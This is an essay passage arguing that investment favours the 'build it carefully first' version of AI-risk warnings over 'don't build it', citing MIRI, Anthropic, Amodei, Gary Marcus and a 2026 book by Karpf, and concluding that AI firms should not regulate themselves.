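Ten researchers could be equally convinced that superhuman AI could kill everyone, yet five might conclude that nobody should build it and five that careful people should build it first. Investors can put money only into the second group's companies. Ten years later, that group might have thousands of employees and wide press coverage, while the first group runs a few small charities. Most people would then hear the second group's version of the warning because it attracted investment, even though nobody had lied. Something like this has happened to MIRI and Anthropic. Anthropic raised about 60 times as much from its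 share sale as donors expected to give to AI safety in all of 2026.

The version of the warning that attracts money also gives the people who hold it a reason to keep building AI. Amodei argues that if Anthropic stopped, it might simply leave the technology to authoritarian governments. That could still be true, but investors have a strong interest in his believing it, so other people should examine this claim more carefully than the warning of catastrophe.

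According to Talking Points Memo, Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who has criticised AI hype for years, thinks Coxon exaggerates what AI will do soon but gives a plausible account of dangerous thinking inside the companies. One can accept that the people building AI are frightened without accepting the dates they predict, their probabilities or their reasons for continuing to build it.

Sincere concern about AI's risks also does not qualify a company to regulate itself. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes the risks worse, and is willing to grant that his concern is genuine. But Anthropic was winning the race that Amodei wanted to slow, and Karpf does not think the industry should police itself. Similarly, a bank needs an inspector its chief executive cannot dismiss, even if he sincerely fears a financial crisis.
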